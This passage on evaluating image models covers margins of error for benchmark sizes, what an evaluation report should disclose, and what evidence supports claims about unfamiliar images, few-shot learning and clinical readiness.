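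$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 2.8 percentage points for 1,000 questions. If those questions were divided evenly among the five types of image, each type would have 200, and the margin would be 6.4 points. A benchmark therefore needs more questions to rank models on one type of image than to rank them overall.

The report should also give the exact prompts, class names, test images and model version. Corley and colleagues recommend that researchers mark which scores they measured themselves and which they copied, and repeat affordable experiments at least three times. Researchers who change both a model's design and its training data should, they recommend, test each change separately.

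None of this would be enough to justify using a model on patients. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* argues that benchmarks should be used only to select promising systems, because many systems that were accurate on past cases have failed in practice, and some with modest scores have helped.

To support a claim that a model handles web images in general, testers should draw a broad sample of them without first checking which ones the model gets right. The sample should include rare subjects, and testers should report results for naming, counting, reading and judging positions separately, since a model can do well at one and fail at another on the same photograph.

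A claim about unfamiliar images requires evidence that they are unfamiliar. Ideally, the developer would search the pretraining data for similar images and publish how many it found, as OpenAI did for MNIST. Newly made images are not enough, because a new photograph of a dog is still a familiar kind of image. The developer should report linear probe results where possible, to distinguish poor features from a poor match between features and words. It should also report the scores of untrained people who were given the same class names.

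To support a claim of quick learning, the report should show accuracy with no examples, then one, two, four and more per class. The count should include any labelled images used to choose settings, such as $\alpha$ in weight averaging. People should be tested with the same examples and instructions, so that a task that is hard for any beginner isn't treated as a failure specific to the model. If the model's parameters changed, the report should also give its scores on other tests before and after the change, because a model that learns to classify tissue patches but becomes less accurate on traffic signs has become more specialised.
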